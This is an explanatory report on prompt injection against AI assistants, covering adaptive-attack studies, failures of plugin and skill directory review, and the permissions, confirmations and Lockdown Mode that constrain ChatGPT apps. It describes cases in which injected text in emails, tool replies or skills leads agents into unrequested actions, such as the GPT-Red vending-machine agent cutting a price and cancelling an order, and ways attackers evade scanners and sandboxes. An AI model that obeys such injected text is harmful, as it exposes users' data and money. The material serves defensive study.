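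One of the 12 defences was Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist injection. Attacks against it succeeded 2% of the time on a static benchmark, but the adaptive attack succeeded 96% of the time. Defences that only reworded the prompt did no better, and neither did most separate detectors, which check text for signs of an attack. The most resistant detector still let 71% of attacks through. On a subset of the tests, the human competitors together broke every scenario, while automated search broke 69%.

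These attackers had plenty of computing power, and in some tests they knew how the defence worked, so the 96% figure does not predict the success rate in ordinary use. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) found a smaller gap on a small open model. Averaged across several defences, the highest success rate rose from 21.7% with static attacks to 41.8% with adaptive ones. Both studies found that a good score on a static test is weak evidence that a defence will withstand someone trying to beat it.

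Nasr and colleagues attribute the weakness of trained defences partly to training on fixed sets of attacks. A model can learn to resist those attacks and still fail on new ones. They note that in earlier work on image recognition, training made models robust only when researchers kept improving the attacks against the model as it learned.

For OpenAI's GPT-Red, Wallace and colleagues trained an attacking language model together with several defending models. In each round, the attacker could change one piece of outside text, such as the body of an email or the description of a calendar event. Training rewarded the attacker if its text misdirected the defender, and the defender if it ignored the text and finished the user's task. As the defenders improved, old attacks stopped working and the attacker had to find new ones. Training the attacker alone took about as much computing power as OpenAI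 uses for the same stage of training a recent GPT-5 model.

The researchers also tried GPT-Red on a working system, an AI-run vending machine in OpenAI's office that took messages from customers. After practising in a simulation, GPT-Red got the machine's agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents and to cancel another customer's order.

OpenAI had used weaker versions of GPT-Red in training since GPT-5.2, and it used GPT-Red itself to train GPT-5.6. When Wallace and colleagues recreated the setting of Gray Swan's competition, GPT-Red's attacks on GPT-5.6 succeeded less than 4% of the time. GPT-5.6 also resisted all the human-written attacks they replayed from the competition, though this test was static, meaning the attacks did not adapt to the model's responses.

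Wallace and colleagues then tested GPT-5.6 on strong attacks and whole types of task that they had kept out of its training. The improvement carried over to these unfamiliar cases, where the model resisted between just over 50% and 89% of attacks, depending on the test. They still describe robustness as "far from solved". OpenAI ran all these tests, mostly with the same attacker that it had used in training, so an outside attacker with different methods might succeed more often. However, the tests in the competition setting left out the additional protections around OpenAI's products, which would make real attacks harder.

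Google DeepMind published a newer adaptive test in November 2026, in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026). It used 100 artificial scenarios in which a user asks for one thing, such as booking a tutor, and text in a tool's reply is meant to trigger an unrelated action, such as recording a blood-pressure reading. A group of cooperating AI agents had up to 320 attempts per scenario to make the model take the unrelated action. Gemini 4 Argon, Google's newest model, resisted every attempt in 66 of the 100 scenarios. Three smaller Gemini models did so in between 1 and 10 scenarios, and the open models Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash did so in one each.

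Kurakin and colleagues deliberately chose harmless injected actions, which makes the test stricter in one respect, because a model that would refuse to forward someone's passwords might still record a blood-pressure reading. They were testing whether models stick to the user's request at all, and they argue that an attacker could combine several innocent-looking steps to produce a harmful result. They didn't test GPT-5.6 or any Claude model.

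More capable models were also better attackers. With 150 attempts per scenario, the three smaller Gemini models never succeeded against Gemini 4 Argon. When Argon attacked a copy of itself, it succeeded in 13 of the 100 scenarios. A developer who trains a model to resist today's attackers will therefore have to repeat the training as better attackers appear.

For these tests, Google had switched off the defences that surround its Gemini models. In a separate trial with those defences on, the researchers broke Gemini 3.6 Flash in 6 of 80 scenarios within 25 attempts. That trial used an older benchmark and a different attacker, so comparing the two results doesn't show how much the defences helped. Kurakin and colleagues still conclude that developers should probably not rely on training alone. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) supports a similar conclusion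 with a narrower test, in which an adaptive attacker tried to extract secrets placed in the model's instructions. Every defence that relied on the model eventually failed, but a filter in ordinary program code that checked each reply before the user received it prevented any secret from leaking in 15,000 attacks.

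## How plugin directories check what they list

A platform can also try to keep a bad plugin out of its directory, so that the model never reads the plugin's text. Suppose a travel company submits a plugin that searches for flights. A reviewer can read the description, open the privacy policy, ask why a flight search needs the user's date of birth, and run a few searches to see whether the results make sense.

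The reviewer can't read the code on the travel company's server. The company might sell everyone's search history while its server returns correct flights, and the test results would look the same. The company could also change the code the day after approval.

Amazon and Google met both problems years before ChatGPT had plugins, when they opened their voice assistants to outside developers.

### Voice apps for Alexa and Google Assistant

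Amazon calls the third-party voice apps for its Alexa assistant "skills". They are programs, unlike the written instructions called skills in ChatGPT. Amazon holds the list of phrases an app can recognise, and code that the developer controls determines how Alexa replies. Google's voice apps, called "actions", worked in a similar way.

In *Dangerous Skills Got Certified* (2020), Cheng, Wilson and colleagues tested whether the two companies enforced their own rules. Between April 2019 and July 2020 they submitted hundreds of voice apps, each built to break one of 55 content or privacy policies. They kept the apps simple to give reviewers a fair chance of catching the violations. Some apps told the user a single fact and ended the session, while others promised a story and asked for personal information in the opening sentence. The researchers put a spoken warning before the worst content and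 removed the offending material once an app had passed.

| Store and category | Apps submitted | Apps approved |
|---|---|---|
| Alexa, general | 115 | 115 |
| Alexa, children | 119 | 119 |
| Google, general | 201 | 104 |
| Google, children | 180 | 44 |

Amazon approved 193 of the 234 Alexa apps at the first attempt. To get the other 41 approved, the researchers added a counter so that each app broke the rule only after the first few sessions. Amazon's testers normally tried fewer than three replies and never reached that point. Google still rejected 233 apps after the researchers tried the same method.

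Some of Amazon's approvals are harder to excuse, because its testers could have caught the problem without access to the developer's server. One children's app asked for the child's full name, although the researchers had stated on the submission form that it collected no personal information. Amazon's testers (human or automated) entered full names and still approved it. Amazon rejected another app twice for hate speech, then accepted it on the third attempt with the same content. The researchers also once submitted 20 rule-breaking apps from one account within ten minutes, and Amazon approved all 20 that day.

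An experiment like this measures how easily a bad app can get in, not how many bad apps real developers publish. To get some idea of how many they publish, Cheng and colleagues tested 755 of the 3,401 children's skills then on Alexa and found 31 that broke the rules and 34 that didn't work. The share in the whole category was probably lower, because they had picked skills with a privacy policy or poor ratings, which seemed more likely to have problems. They found one violation among all 114 of Google's children's apps.

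*Researchers Snuck 234 Policy-Flouting Alexa Skills Past Amazon* pointed out, in a reply to the findings, that Amazon also checks skills after publication, especially those for children. A dangerous skill may also sit in the store without anyone using it. Both points are reasonable, but neither is much evidence that the review itself works. Amazon told the researchers that it had added further checks.

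For *Hey Alexa, is this Skill Safe?* (2021), Lentzsch, Shah and colleagues collected the listings of 90,194 different skills from the Alexa stores of seven countries in January 2020. They also published a few skills of their own to see what Amazon would notice.

Amazon let researchers publish Alexa skills under the developer names Microsoft, Samsung, Ring and Withings, but stopped them when they tried Philips. The researchers attributed the inconsistency to manual checking by different employees. A user who sees "Ring" under a skill might well link their doorbell account to it.

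Their trip planner is the clearest example of a change after approval. It passed review as an app that suggested an itinerary, and the researchers then changed the code so that it asked for the user's phone number, supposedly to text them the itinerary. Amazon reviewed a skill again if the developer changed the phrases it could recognise, but not if they changed the code behind it. A dishonest developer could therefore register phrases for collecting a phone number before the review and start using them only after approval.

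Lentzsch and colleagues also read the privacy policies of skills that had requested permission to use sensitive data, such as an address. About 23% did not fully disclose the kinds of data involved. Weak review also made it possible for a skill to intercept another skill's users by imitating its name, but the researchers found no substantial abuse of this kind in early 2020.

Cheng's group recommends on its VPA Sec Lab website that platforms review a voice app again whenever the developer changes any part of it. But a platform can't see changes on someone else's server, so it would have to rely on the developer to report them or keep testing the app to detect them.

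Software can do some of this testing. According to Cheng and colleagues, a tool called SkillExplorer tested 28,904 Alexa skills and 1,897 Google actions and identified more than 1,000 that broke the rules when asking for personal information. *SkillDetective*, a paper on a later tool, criticises SkillExplorer for checking little besides data collection and for ignoring replies that come as recordings or images. A platform can run such a tool over its whole store every week, which no team of human reviewers could do. A developer who knows how the tool asks its questions can still evade it by using a counter to delay the forbidden behaviour until the test is likely to be over.

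### The first ChatGPT plugin store

OpenAI's 2023 plugins also ran on developers' servers. In *Exploring ChatGPT App Ecosystem*, Yan, Wan and colleagues (2024) studied 1,038 of them and followed the plugin store from November 2023, when it stopped accepting new plugins, until it closed in April 2024.

To learn what passed between ChatGPT and a plugin, the researchers first built their own plugin with a small server and a Google login. They used it through ChatGPT, recorded every request that arrived, and captured the network traffic on their side. ChatGPT relied on the manifest, which OpenAI required every developer to place at the same path on its web domain.

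That gave them a way to examine other people's plugins. They took the web address of a plugin's legal document from the store, kept the domain, added the standard path, and tried to open the result. If they got the manifest, they compared it with the store listing, then used the addresses in it to send requests straight to the developer's server. They call these steps a three-layer assessment, which can detect five kinds of exposure. They repeated the assessment on 9 April 2024, the store's last day.

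| Layer | Exposure | Plugins at first check | Plugins on 9 April 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| File leakage | An outsider can read the manifest | 368 | 282 |
| Data consistency | The manifest and the store listing differ | 69 | 61 |
| Server access | A server with no extra login answers outsiders | 141 | 89 |
| Server access | A server that should require a login answers outsiders | 24 | 17 |
| Server access | A server answers outsiders who use a token from the manifest | 8 | 5 |

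The biggest number is probably the least worrying. ChatGPT had to fetch the manifest from a known address, so it is not surprising that other people could too. It is also not obviously wrong for a weather service to answer anyone who asks. Yan and colleagues reply that outsiders could overload such a server or build a competing product on it without permission, but those are mostly the developer's problems. The last two rows matter more to users, because in those 32 cases the researchers got valid data even though the developer had set up a login or a token to keep strangers out.

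Of the 69 mismatches, 34 were in names, 8 in descriptions and 27 in links to legal documents. Some developers may have forgotten to update a file. Others may have wanted a better position in the store, which listed plugins alphabetically, so a name beginning with "AAA" would appear near the top. A mismatched description could be more serious, because the model used the description in the manifest to choose plugins.

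A reviewer could have caught many of these faults without seeing any server code. OpenAI required every plugin to link to a legal document, but 271 of the 1,038 links failed when Yan and colleagues' software tried to open them. Another 118 led to pages with no legal text, mostly company home pages. The researchers classed only 116 of the documents as privacy policies. They say OpenAI neither specified what the documents should contain nor reviewed their contents.

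OpenAI's security team acknowledged the findings but told the researchers that fixing the problems was outside its scope. The researchers had not contacted each developer because there were too many, and they don't know whether OpenAI did. The numbers had fallen by April, but the store was about to close, so some developers may have switched off their servers for that reason.

Yan and colleagues found that 417 of the plugins continued as GPTs after the store closed. The developers' servers for 41 of these GPTs still responded to requests from outsiders.

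### ClawHub

OpenClaw is an AI assistant that people run on their own computers, and ClawHub is the directory where they find skills for it. The assistant was previously called Clawdbot and then Moltbot, according to The Hacker News (2026). Its skills resemble ChatGPT's. A reviewer can download and read a skill's whole package, which was never possible with an Alexa skill. A harmful skill could do more damage, however, because OpenClaw skills get broad access to the user's machine.

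For *ClawHavoc* (2026), by the security company Koi, a researcher and his OpenClaw bot audited all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub and classed 341 (about 12%) as malicious. The researcher checked each finding himself. Of the 341, 335 seemed to come from a single campaign.

Those 335 posed as useful tools, such as a YouTube summariser or a tracker for cryptocurrency wallets. The instructions looked professional, but they told the user to install another program before the skill would work. On a Mac, that program was Atomic Stealer, which criminals rent out for stealing passwords and cryptocurrency. The package itself contained no malware. For Windows users, the attackers put the program in a password-protected archive, which antivirus software can't look inside.

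Two of the remaining six skills hid the attack in the middle of otherwise working code. The attack ran when the user did an ordinary search, so a reviewer who checked only the installation steps would have missed it.

Several other companies counted malicious skills on ClawHub in early 2026, and their totals are hard to compare:

- Koi kept scanning as ClawHub grew past 10,700 skills, and by 16 February it had reached 824.
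- SlowMist, another security company, put out an alert covering 472 malicious skills and related indicators, according to the news site Coinlive. Indicators are traces of an attack, such as web addresses, so the 472 are not necessarily all skills. Coinlive's report on SlowMist's monitoring also gives the figure of 341 identified skills, the same as Koi's.
- Antiy's *ClawHavoc*, by a Chinese security company, gives at least 1,184. This is a historical total that includes skills ClawHub had already removed, and one author had uploaded 677 of them.
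- Bitdefender reported that about 17% of the skills it had analysed from the first few weeks were malicious.

So the totals differ partly because the companies counted at different times and partly because they counted different things. The number of malicious skills is also a poor guide to the number of attackers, because one person can upload hundreds of copies, and it doesn't show how many users installed them. If Koi's 824 malicious skills are measured against a total of 10,700, the malicious share had fallen to about 8%, even though the number had more than doubled. The first wave of attackers may have slowed down, or honest developers may have arrived faster.

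ClawHub responded to the February reports by adding two automatic checks, the malware-scanning service VirusTotal and a code scanner called ClawScan. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, then looked for malicious skills that got past these checks. Between February and May 2026, it found five that users could still download.

Two of the five repeated the trick from Koi's report, with the same kind of fake prerequisite pointing to a new server. Their publisher uploaded them on 17 May, more than three months after the original campaign became public. ClawHub's automatic audit gave one a "Pass" and the other no verdict, a poor result given that the scanners had hundreds of earlier examples of the pattern. In a third skill, the attacker added 22 megabytes of meaningless characters to a text file, because many scanners skip very large files.

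The other two skills worked without malware. Money-radar gave advice on banks, brokers and cryptocurrency exchanges. Before answering any question, it fetched a list of about 60 products from the publisher's website, and it instructed the assistant to always use the links in the list, which earned the publisher a commission. The publisher could change the recommendations at any time without editing the skill, much as Lentzsch and colleagues had changed their trip planner. Letssendit had users' assistants pool cryptocurrency to launch a new token, while the operator bought in first at the lowest price.

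OpenClaw deleted all five after Unit 42 reported them. Unit 42 was looking for interesting failures and did not estimate a miss rate, so one can't be calculated by dividing its five cases by the more than 50,000 skills covered in Tencent's *We Scanned 50,000 Skills* (April 2026). Tencent's scan also found newer attacks that work through a skill's normal functions, as money-radar does. These are hard for a scanner to detect because there may be no suspicious program to find.

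Since June, ClawHub has also worked with the chipmaker NVIDIA, which runs its own analysis tool on every skill and helps document what each one does. This documentation might have exposed money-radar's links, but it would have been less useful against the 22 megabytes of padding.

### Malware from a custom GPT

In late September 2026, people who searched Google for "chatgpt" saw sponsored links to a custom GPT called "Plus 5.6". The GPT's page was on chatgpt.com, OpenAI's real site. When someone tried to use the GPT, it replied that the service was unavailable and gave them a link to a "Backup Domain".

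Help Net Security's *Malicious Custom GPT on chatgpt.com lures users into installing a RAT* reports that the link led to a Google Sites page disguised as a test to prove that the visitor was human. To pass, visitors had to copy a command and run it on their computer. The command installed a remote access trojan, a program that lets an attacker control the machine.

The security company Huntress had responded to at least 40 incidents that began at that Google Sites address, and confirmed that two of them had come through a custom GPT. The other victims may have reached the page another way, or Huntress may have been unable to trace their route, so two is a minimum. Even so, the case is weak evidence that custom GPTs are a major source of malware. The GPT was one of several routes to the page, and the attackers probably used it mainly for its trustworthy address.

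A check of the GPT's technical connections would probably have found nothing, because the GPT only had to show a message with a link. The victims reached it by clicking an advertisement, not by browsing a catalogue, and saw OpenAI's domain in the address bar. Stricter rules for directory listings do little about a page that people reach from outside the directory.

OpenAI removed the GPT after Huntress reported it. The attackers soon made another and advertised it the same way. When Help Net Security checked, the second one was still online, though it no longer sent people to the malicious page. Huntress notes that such campaigns often last only hours or days before a provider takes them down, which is long enough to trick people.

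### OpenAI's submission rules and the Verified badge

When apps launched in ChatGPT, only seven partners could offer them: Booking.com, Canva, Coursera, Expedia, Figma, Spotify and Zillow. Since December 2025, OpenAI has reviewed other developers' apps before listing them. From March 2026, developers could also distribute approved apps as plugins for Codex, so one approval can now make an app available to users of several products.

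According to VentureBeat's (2025) summary, the rules in December 2025 required apps to be suitable for a general audience, including teenagers, and to have a clear privacy policy and a support contact. They forbade advertising and deceptive behaviour, and already banned apps from collecting whole chats. Apps had to label any action that sent data out of ChatGPT or changed something elsewhere, and the user had to confirm the action.

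As written, these rules address several of the complaints about the first store. Reviewers can confirm that a privacy policy exists and that a tool doesn't ask for a whole conversation. They can't as easily check whether a developer keeps data longer than it promised, and OpenAI makes developers responsible for data once it has left ChatGPT.

The timing of the review remains a weakness, because eligible updates to a public plugin go live after automated checks. These checks can catch a new tool that has no label, but not a change in what the server does with a request if the tool's name, description and inputs stay the same. ChatGPT plugins in 2026 share this weakness with Alexa skills in 2020.

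OpenAI says that it reviews plugins with its Verified badge for "quality, reliability, and usefulness", but it does not list security. A company choosing between two calendar plugins can take the badge as a sign that one of them works well. It still has to do its own security review, as OpenAI acknowledges, and find out where its employees' calendar data will go.

Individual users have no such review to rely on and will naturally read "Verified" as "safe". A name such as "Quality reviewed" would describe the badge better.

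Some plugins never reach the public directory. Members of a company can share plugins with each other, and its administrators can import a catalogue from GitHub and have it update daily. The company has to check these plugins itself. It knows its staff and needs better than OpenAI does, but it may have nobody with time to read each update. A daily update from an outside catalogue can also bring in a change that nobody in the company has seen.

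### Open listing and curation

The argument for letting anyone publish is that no platform can predict what people will find useful. ClawHub grew from 2,857 skills to more than 10,700 by mid-February 2026, and had over 50,000 to scan by April. A teacher who wants a tool for one country's exam syllabus is much more likely to find one in a directory of that size than among tools from seven large companies.

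A directory's size can make it look better than it is, though. Lentzsch and colleagues found 81 Alexa skills that users opened with the same name, "space facts". Amazon put no limit on how many skills one developer could publish, while Google allowed 12 per account and required each name to sound different from the others. Cheng and colleagues suggest that Google's stricter process may explain why it had only 114 apps for children when Amazon had 3,401. Some of Amazon's additional apps were surely good, but others surely duplicated what was already available.

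Reviewing apps before listing them delays developers. Developers who submitted apps to OpenAI in December 2025 could expect the first approved apps to appear early the next year, and OpenAI would review only one version of an app at a time. Delays can also harm users. If a platform followed Cheng's group and put every change through a new review, a developer who had found a security hole would have to leave it open while the fix waited for review.

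Reviewing plugins also gives the platform power over competitors. It can hold up a plugin that does the same job as its own product, and outsiders would find it hard to tell this from ordinary caution. OpenAI offers the Verified programme only to developers it selects, so a small developer with a good plugin may have to compete without the badge. It would help if platforms published their reasons for rejection and let developers appeal.

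Review offers less protection than the word suggests. Google, the stricter of the two voice platforms, still approved 39% of the apps that Cheng and colleagues had designed to break its rules. Careless developers are presumably easier to catch than researchers who know the rules well, but a determined attacker would behave more like the researchers.

A platform can match its level of review to the harm a plugin or skill could do. A plugin that looks up public train times could go live after automated checks, since little can go wrong. If a skill can run programs on someone's computer, or a plugin can read their email, a person should read the instructions and follow the links. A human reviewer would have caught most of the 335 skills in the main campaign Koi reported, because the request to download an unknown program was written in plain English near the top.

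Catching money-radar and the altered trip planner would require another check after approval. The obvious method is unannounced testing from ordinary user accounts, since a developer who can recognise the platform's testers can show them a harmless version. The platform also needs to act quickly on complaints and look for copies when it removes a listing. OpenAI took down the first "Plus 5.6" when Huntress reported it, but the attackers returned with a second.

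## Permissions, confirmations and isolation

Some bad plugins will get past review, and even a good plugin can return text written by a stranger. Suppose the hotel's email to the Lisbon traveller instead contains an instruction for ChatGPT to send the traveller's passport scan to an outside address, and the model tries to follow it.

Ordinary software can still stop this. The email service can refuse to send the message if the traveller only gave ChatGPT permission to read mail. ChatGPT can ask the traveller before sending it, or the traveller's employer may have switched off sending. These checks can work even if the model doesn't notice the attack, provided somebody has chosen the right settings.

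### Sign-in and access scopes

When a user connects an app, the outside service usually asks them to sign in and agree to what ChatGPT may do there. Many services use OAuth, a standard that gives ChatGPT a token instead of the user's password. The token carries scopes, which are permissions such as "read mail" or "send mail". The service checks these scopes on its own computers, so if the traveller has only granted permission to read mail, a request to send it fails whatever the model writes.

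Scopes tend to be broad. A traveller who wants help with one hotel booking will normally have to let ChatGPT read the whole inbox. Companies have a similar problem. OpenAI's *Admin controls, security, and compliance for plugins and apps* describes how an organisation approves access to Outlook, Teams and SharePoint through Entra, Microsoft's system for managing accounts. Entra's confirmation screen has no checkboxes for individual permissions, so the administrator must accept the whole request or cancel it. To drop a required permission, someone must first switch off every action in ChatGPT that needs it, including actions in other Microsoft apps.

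ChatGPT's own permission settings are separate from scopes, though the two are easy to confuse. OpenAI explains that the settings control only when ChatGPT asks before using its access, so switching to "Always ask" doesn't reduce what ChatGPT can reach. A user has to disconnect the account to do that.

### Read and write actions

Within the scopes, an administrator can often let an app read data but not change it. For apps that support these controls, OpenAI lists read and write actions separately and lets the administrator choose in advance whether to enable all new actions, only new read actions, or none.

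The middle choice suits cases such as the March 2026 update that let ChatGPT write to Box and Notion. A company that had approved these apps for looking things up could keep using them that way until someone had reviewed the new abilities. The policy doesn't affect actions that were already on. Some apps lack these controls, so the administrator can only allow or block the whole app.

The outside service and ChatGPT each require separate approval. If a Google administrator grants permission to edit documents, ChatGPT still can't edit them until a ChatGPT administrator enables the action. This is tedious to set up, but it makes one careless approval less likely to give ChatGPT access to everything.

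Blocking write actions would stop the passport scan from leaving by email, but it would not block the route ZombieAgent used, because opening a web page counts as a read action.

### Confirmation before an action

In 2023, OpenAI asked developers to add confirmation steps to their plugins. These steps helped when the model sent a mistaken request to an honest developer's plugin, but they offered little protection against a dishonest developer, who could leave them out.

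ChatGPT now shows the confirmation itself, before the action runs. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* lists four settings, though not every account or app has all of them:

- "Always ask" requires approval for reading as well as for changes.
- "Allow read actions" lets ChatGPT read freely but requires approval for changes.
- "Allow low-risk actions" approves low-risk actions automatically, while ChatGPT may ask about riskier ones or refuse them.
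- "Allow all actions" removes the prompts for every action the app supports. OpenAI warns that it carries elevated risk and leaves it out of the standard account-wide menu, but may offer it for an individual app.

An older-looking version of the administrators' help page labels the last of these "Never ask", which is blunter and probably better.

An action may need extra review if it affects another service, exposes sensitive information or is hard to undo. The passport scan meets at least two of these criteria. OpenAI's examples include sending an email, deleting a file, making a purchase and sharing identity information. The list isn't complete, so a user who picks "Allow low-risk actions" can't always know which actions ChatGPT will take without asking.

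### How carefully people approve

Approval works only if the person looks at what they are approving. *Trusted approval policy for repeated connector write actions*, a post on OpenAI's forum, describes a user who updated project records in Notion through ChatGPT and had to confirm each change. The user approved every request, and asked for a way to allow a particular action permanently or to allow bulk updates for 30 minutes. This is one person's experience, and they may have read every request, but it shows why people want to get rid of prompts even when nothing has gone wrong.

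In *Android Permissions*, Felt, Ha and colleagues (2012) studied whether people noticed the permissions that Android then listed before installing an app. Only 17% of participants paid attention to them during an installation. In the study's online survey, 3% of respondents correctly answered all three questions about what permissions meant.

ChatGPT's confirmation cards should work better than Android's installation screens, because they appear when there is a particular action to judge, while Android listed abstract permissions before the app had done anything. But someone who uses ChatGPT all day may see far more cards than a phone owner saw installation screens.

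Anthropic reported in *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) that users of its coding tool approved 93% of permission prompts. Most of the requests were presumably fine, so this figure doesn't show how often users approved without reading. To measure inattention, a researcher would have to mix harmful requests in with ordinary ones and count how many of the harmful ones users approved.

Even a user who reads the confirmation card carefully can approve a harmful action. The traveller may see a card proposing to send a passport scan to an address that the attacker chose to resemble the hotel's. The request looks plausible because hotels do ask for passports. The card shows the app and the proposed action, but to spot the fraud the traveller would have to go back to the original email and work out why ChatGPT proposed the action.

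Alternatively, software can do some of the approving. OpenAI's *Permission modes* describes three arrangements for ChatGPT's desktop app. In the default one, ChatGPT can edit files in its own workspace and asks the user for any further access. With "Auto-review", ChatGPT checks these requests itself, and OpenAI warns that it can make mistakes. With "Full access", it can edit any file on the computer and run commands over the network without approval.

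Auto-review avoids the boredom that sets in when a person has to answer dozens of prompts, which is a real advantage. But it hands the check back to an AI system, and the check's main attraction was that it didn't depend on one. Auto-review seems reasonable for routine edits to files that the user can restore, but a poor choice for sending money.

### Consent to events that haven't happened

Approval is harder to interpret when an incoming message starts the task. In June, the traveller might tell ChatGPT to look for another flight whenever the airline writes about a schedule change. If someone posing as the airline sends a message in September, ChatGPT is acting on a message the traveller has never seen, under a rule the traveller approved three months earlier.

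The task still pauses for approvals, and OpenAI limits it to the connected account and the access it already has. A traveller who has kept the stricter settings will therefore get an approval request before the task sends anything.

This request may arrive hours after the event, while the traveller is doing something else, and a busy inbox could produce many of them. The task will stop less often as the user switches off more prompts. If an app is set to "Allow all actions", a stranger's email could presumably start a task that changes something without any further decision by the user.

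OpenAI also lets users share event-triggered tasks. Each recipient schedules a separate copy, which runs with the recipient's own apps and permissions. By scheduling it, the recipient consents to having someone else's instructions carried out on future messages.

It would be sensible to treat approval of the rule as approval only to read and draft, and to ask again before anything leaves the account. OpenAI is more cautious in ChatGPT for Healthcare, where mistakes could be especially serious. Event-triggered tasks are off by default there, and OpenAI tells customers not to use them for protected health information.

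### Administrator policy

An employer or school can make some of these decisions for everyone. The starting point depends on the type of account, according to OpenAI and its help page on plugins:

| Type of account | Apps at the start | Who can restrict them |
|---|---|---|
| Enterprise and Edu | A selected set is on in new workspaces, and later additions are generally off | Administrators, for everyone or by role |
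| Business | On | Administrators, for the whole workspace |
| Personal | The user installs plugins and connects accounts | The user |

Individual features show the same difference. When OpenAI combined its actions for Google Docs, Sheets and Slides in the Google Drive app, it turned them on for Business but left them off for Enterprise and Edu until an administrator enabled them. Small firms without a security team are more likely to be on the Business plan, so the customers least able to review new actions may get them first. They also get a product that works without lengthy setup, which is presumably why they chose it.

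Installing a plugin and allowing its apps are separate settings. An Enterprise administrator could install a sales plugin for everyone but let only the sales team use the customer database inside it. Other employees would have the plugin and its written instructions, but no access to the database through it. Enterprise members also need a separate permission to create plugins that use MCP servers, which OpenAI leaves off by default.

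Role settings do not fully restrict access to a plugin that contains only skills. An administrator can choose which roles get the plugin automatically, but once it is on for the workspace, other eligible members can use it too, even if their role shows "Disabled". This hardly matters for a template that formats meeting notes, but it matters more if the plugin's instructions describe how the company decides whom to lay off.

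Administrators can also limit which content an app reaches, but these limits have gaps. In Google Drive, they can block a whole shared drive but not individual folders or files. In Microsoft Teams, the rules for teams don't cover ordinary one-to-one chats. In Outlook, they can exclude emails with a chosen sensitivity label, but ChatGPT doesn't separately inspect the labels inside attached files.

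An empty list can allow everything or block everything, depending on the setting. If an administrator leaves the list of allowed email domains empty, members can connect accounts from any domain, but an explicitly empty list of allowed shared drives in Google Drive blocks all shared drives. Someone who knows only the first rule could easily guess the second wrong, so OpenAI's advice to test one permitted item and one restricted item after each change is worth following.

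An Enterprise customer can also ask OpenAI's support staff to block employees from connecting work accounts to their personal ChatGPT. In OpenAI's example, Acme has restricted its domain, so ChatGPT stops Alice from connecting her acme.com account from a personal workspace. The restriction covers only certain apps. It doesn't disconnect accounts that people linked earlier, so Alice would keep her access if she had connected hers the week before.

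After a leak, eligible Enterprise and Edu customers may be able to check records of what an app received and returned, which can help them identify the documents that may have been exposed. Coverage varies by app, and Business administrators don't have access to these records.

### What a personal user has instead

Personal users have no administrator, so they manage permissions themselves. They can set a default permission and a different one for each connected account. For example, they can let ChatGPT read a calendar freely but require approval for everything in a work inbox. They can disconnect an account in ChatGPT, and the outside service may also let them remove the link there. If something doesn't work, they can contact OpenAI Support.

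Nobody else reviews a personal user's choices. That user may see an "Always allow" button, which permits an app's supported future actions without repeated prompts. OpenAI does not offer this lasting permission to members of managed workspaces, or for actions that need additional safety review. Personal users can therefore turn off more of the prompts than workspace members can, even though they have no security team.

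A good argument for this is that the account belongs to the user, and someone who updates a personal reading list fifty times a week shouldn't have to confirm each update. But a person who presses the button to finish one task may not remember it six months later, when a different plugin uses the same account. It would help if such permissions expired after a period without use.

### Lockdown Mode

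Personal users can also choose a much stricter setting, Lockdown Mode. OpenAI released it for Enterprise, Edu and some other organisational plans on 13 February 2026, and began extending it to personal and self-serve Business accounts on 4 June. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) says that it is meant for a small group of people at higher risk, such as executives and security teams, and that most users don't need it.

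OpenAI designed Lockdown Mode to stop private data from leaking, even if an attacker has already misled the model. In this mode, ChatGPT can read only stored copies of web pages, so browsing sends no live requests outside OpenAI's network. OpenAI also disables deep research and agent mode, and blocks network access for code written in Canvas, ChatGPT's editing space. OpenAI calls these restrictions deterministic, meaning that they follow fixed rules rather than the model's judgment in each case.

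Lockdown Mode mostly removes the last of the three conditions for a leak, a way to send the data out. Simon Willison (2026), a software developer who calls the three conditions together the "lethal trifecta", wrote that the mode "looks really good to me".

It leaves the other two conditions largely unchanged. According to OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, an injection in a stored web page or an uploaded file can still make an answer wrong. The traveller might get a false summary of the hotel's cancellation policy even if the passport scan is safe. The mode also doesn't change ChatGPT's memory, prevent users from sharing conversations, or affect network access in Codex.

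On personal and self-serve Business accounts, Lockdown Mode stops connected apps from accessing outside services live or making changes in them where this would conflict with its protections. In managed workspaces, it doesn't automatically disable every app, because some organisations depend on them. Administrators choose which apps and actions to keep, so a company can have Lockdown Mode on and still leave a way for data to get out.

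OpenAI ranks app actions by risk for administrators. It advises against any action in an app they don't trust, and against write actions in a trusted app if an attacker might see the result, such as a post to a channel that includes outside contractors. It rates reading through a trusted app as medium risk, because data can't easily leave through such an app, but data read from it can leave by another route.

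A personal user can switch the mode off for one chat from a label beside the text box. This makes people more likely to keep it on the rest of the time, but it also lets someone in a hurry remove the protection in two clicks, possibly in a chat that contains a malicious file. A member of a managed workspace can't remove an assigned Lockdown role this way.

In 2026 the security company Check Point found a way around Lockdown Mode. The Hacker News' *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (2026) reports, quoting Check Point, that the flaw was in the feature that previews web pages inside a chat. ChatGPT ran these previews in a closed environment, but a preview could open a window outside it, where the restrictions did not apply. An attacker could use this to take chat messages or to show a convincing fake update that led to malware. In the desktop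 app, data could be sent out without the user clicking anything.

OpenAI fixed the flaw on 18 September 2026. It was in ordinary application code, so it would have remained even if the model had resisted every injection. Deterministic limits are still easier to repair than a model's judgement, because engineers can find and block a route that a rule missed. However, they have to find every route, and each new feature may add one. In late October another company, Parameter Labs, described a separate flaw in the same preview feature that could let an attacker take over an account through a shared chat link.

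OpenAI puts an "Elevated Risk" label on features outside Lockdown Mode that it considers less well protected, such as the setting that gives Codex internet access. It plans to remove the label from a feature once that feature's protections are good enough for general use. The label has the same problem as Android's permission screens, because it informs only the people who read it.

### Keeping plugins apart

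The limits described so far control what passes between ChatGPT and the outside world. Another approach is to stop a plugin from influencing unrelated requests, which was the problem with AMZPRO and Expedia in 2023.

ChatGPT's administrative settings don't fully separate plugins either. OpenAI notes that several plugins can use the same app, and that disabling the app for one may break the others. Sharing an app lets the user sign in to Gmail once instead of separately for each plugin, but it makes it harder to give a trusted plugin more access to Gmail than an unfamiliar one.

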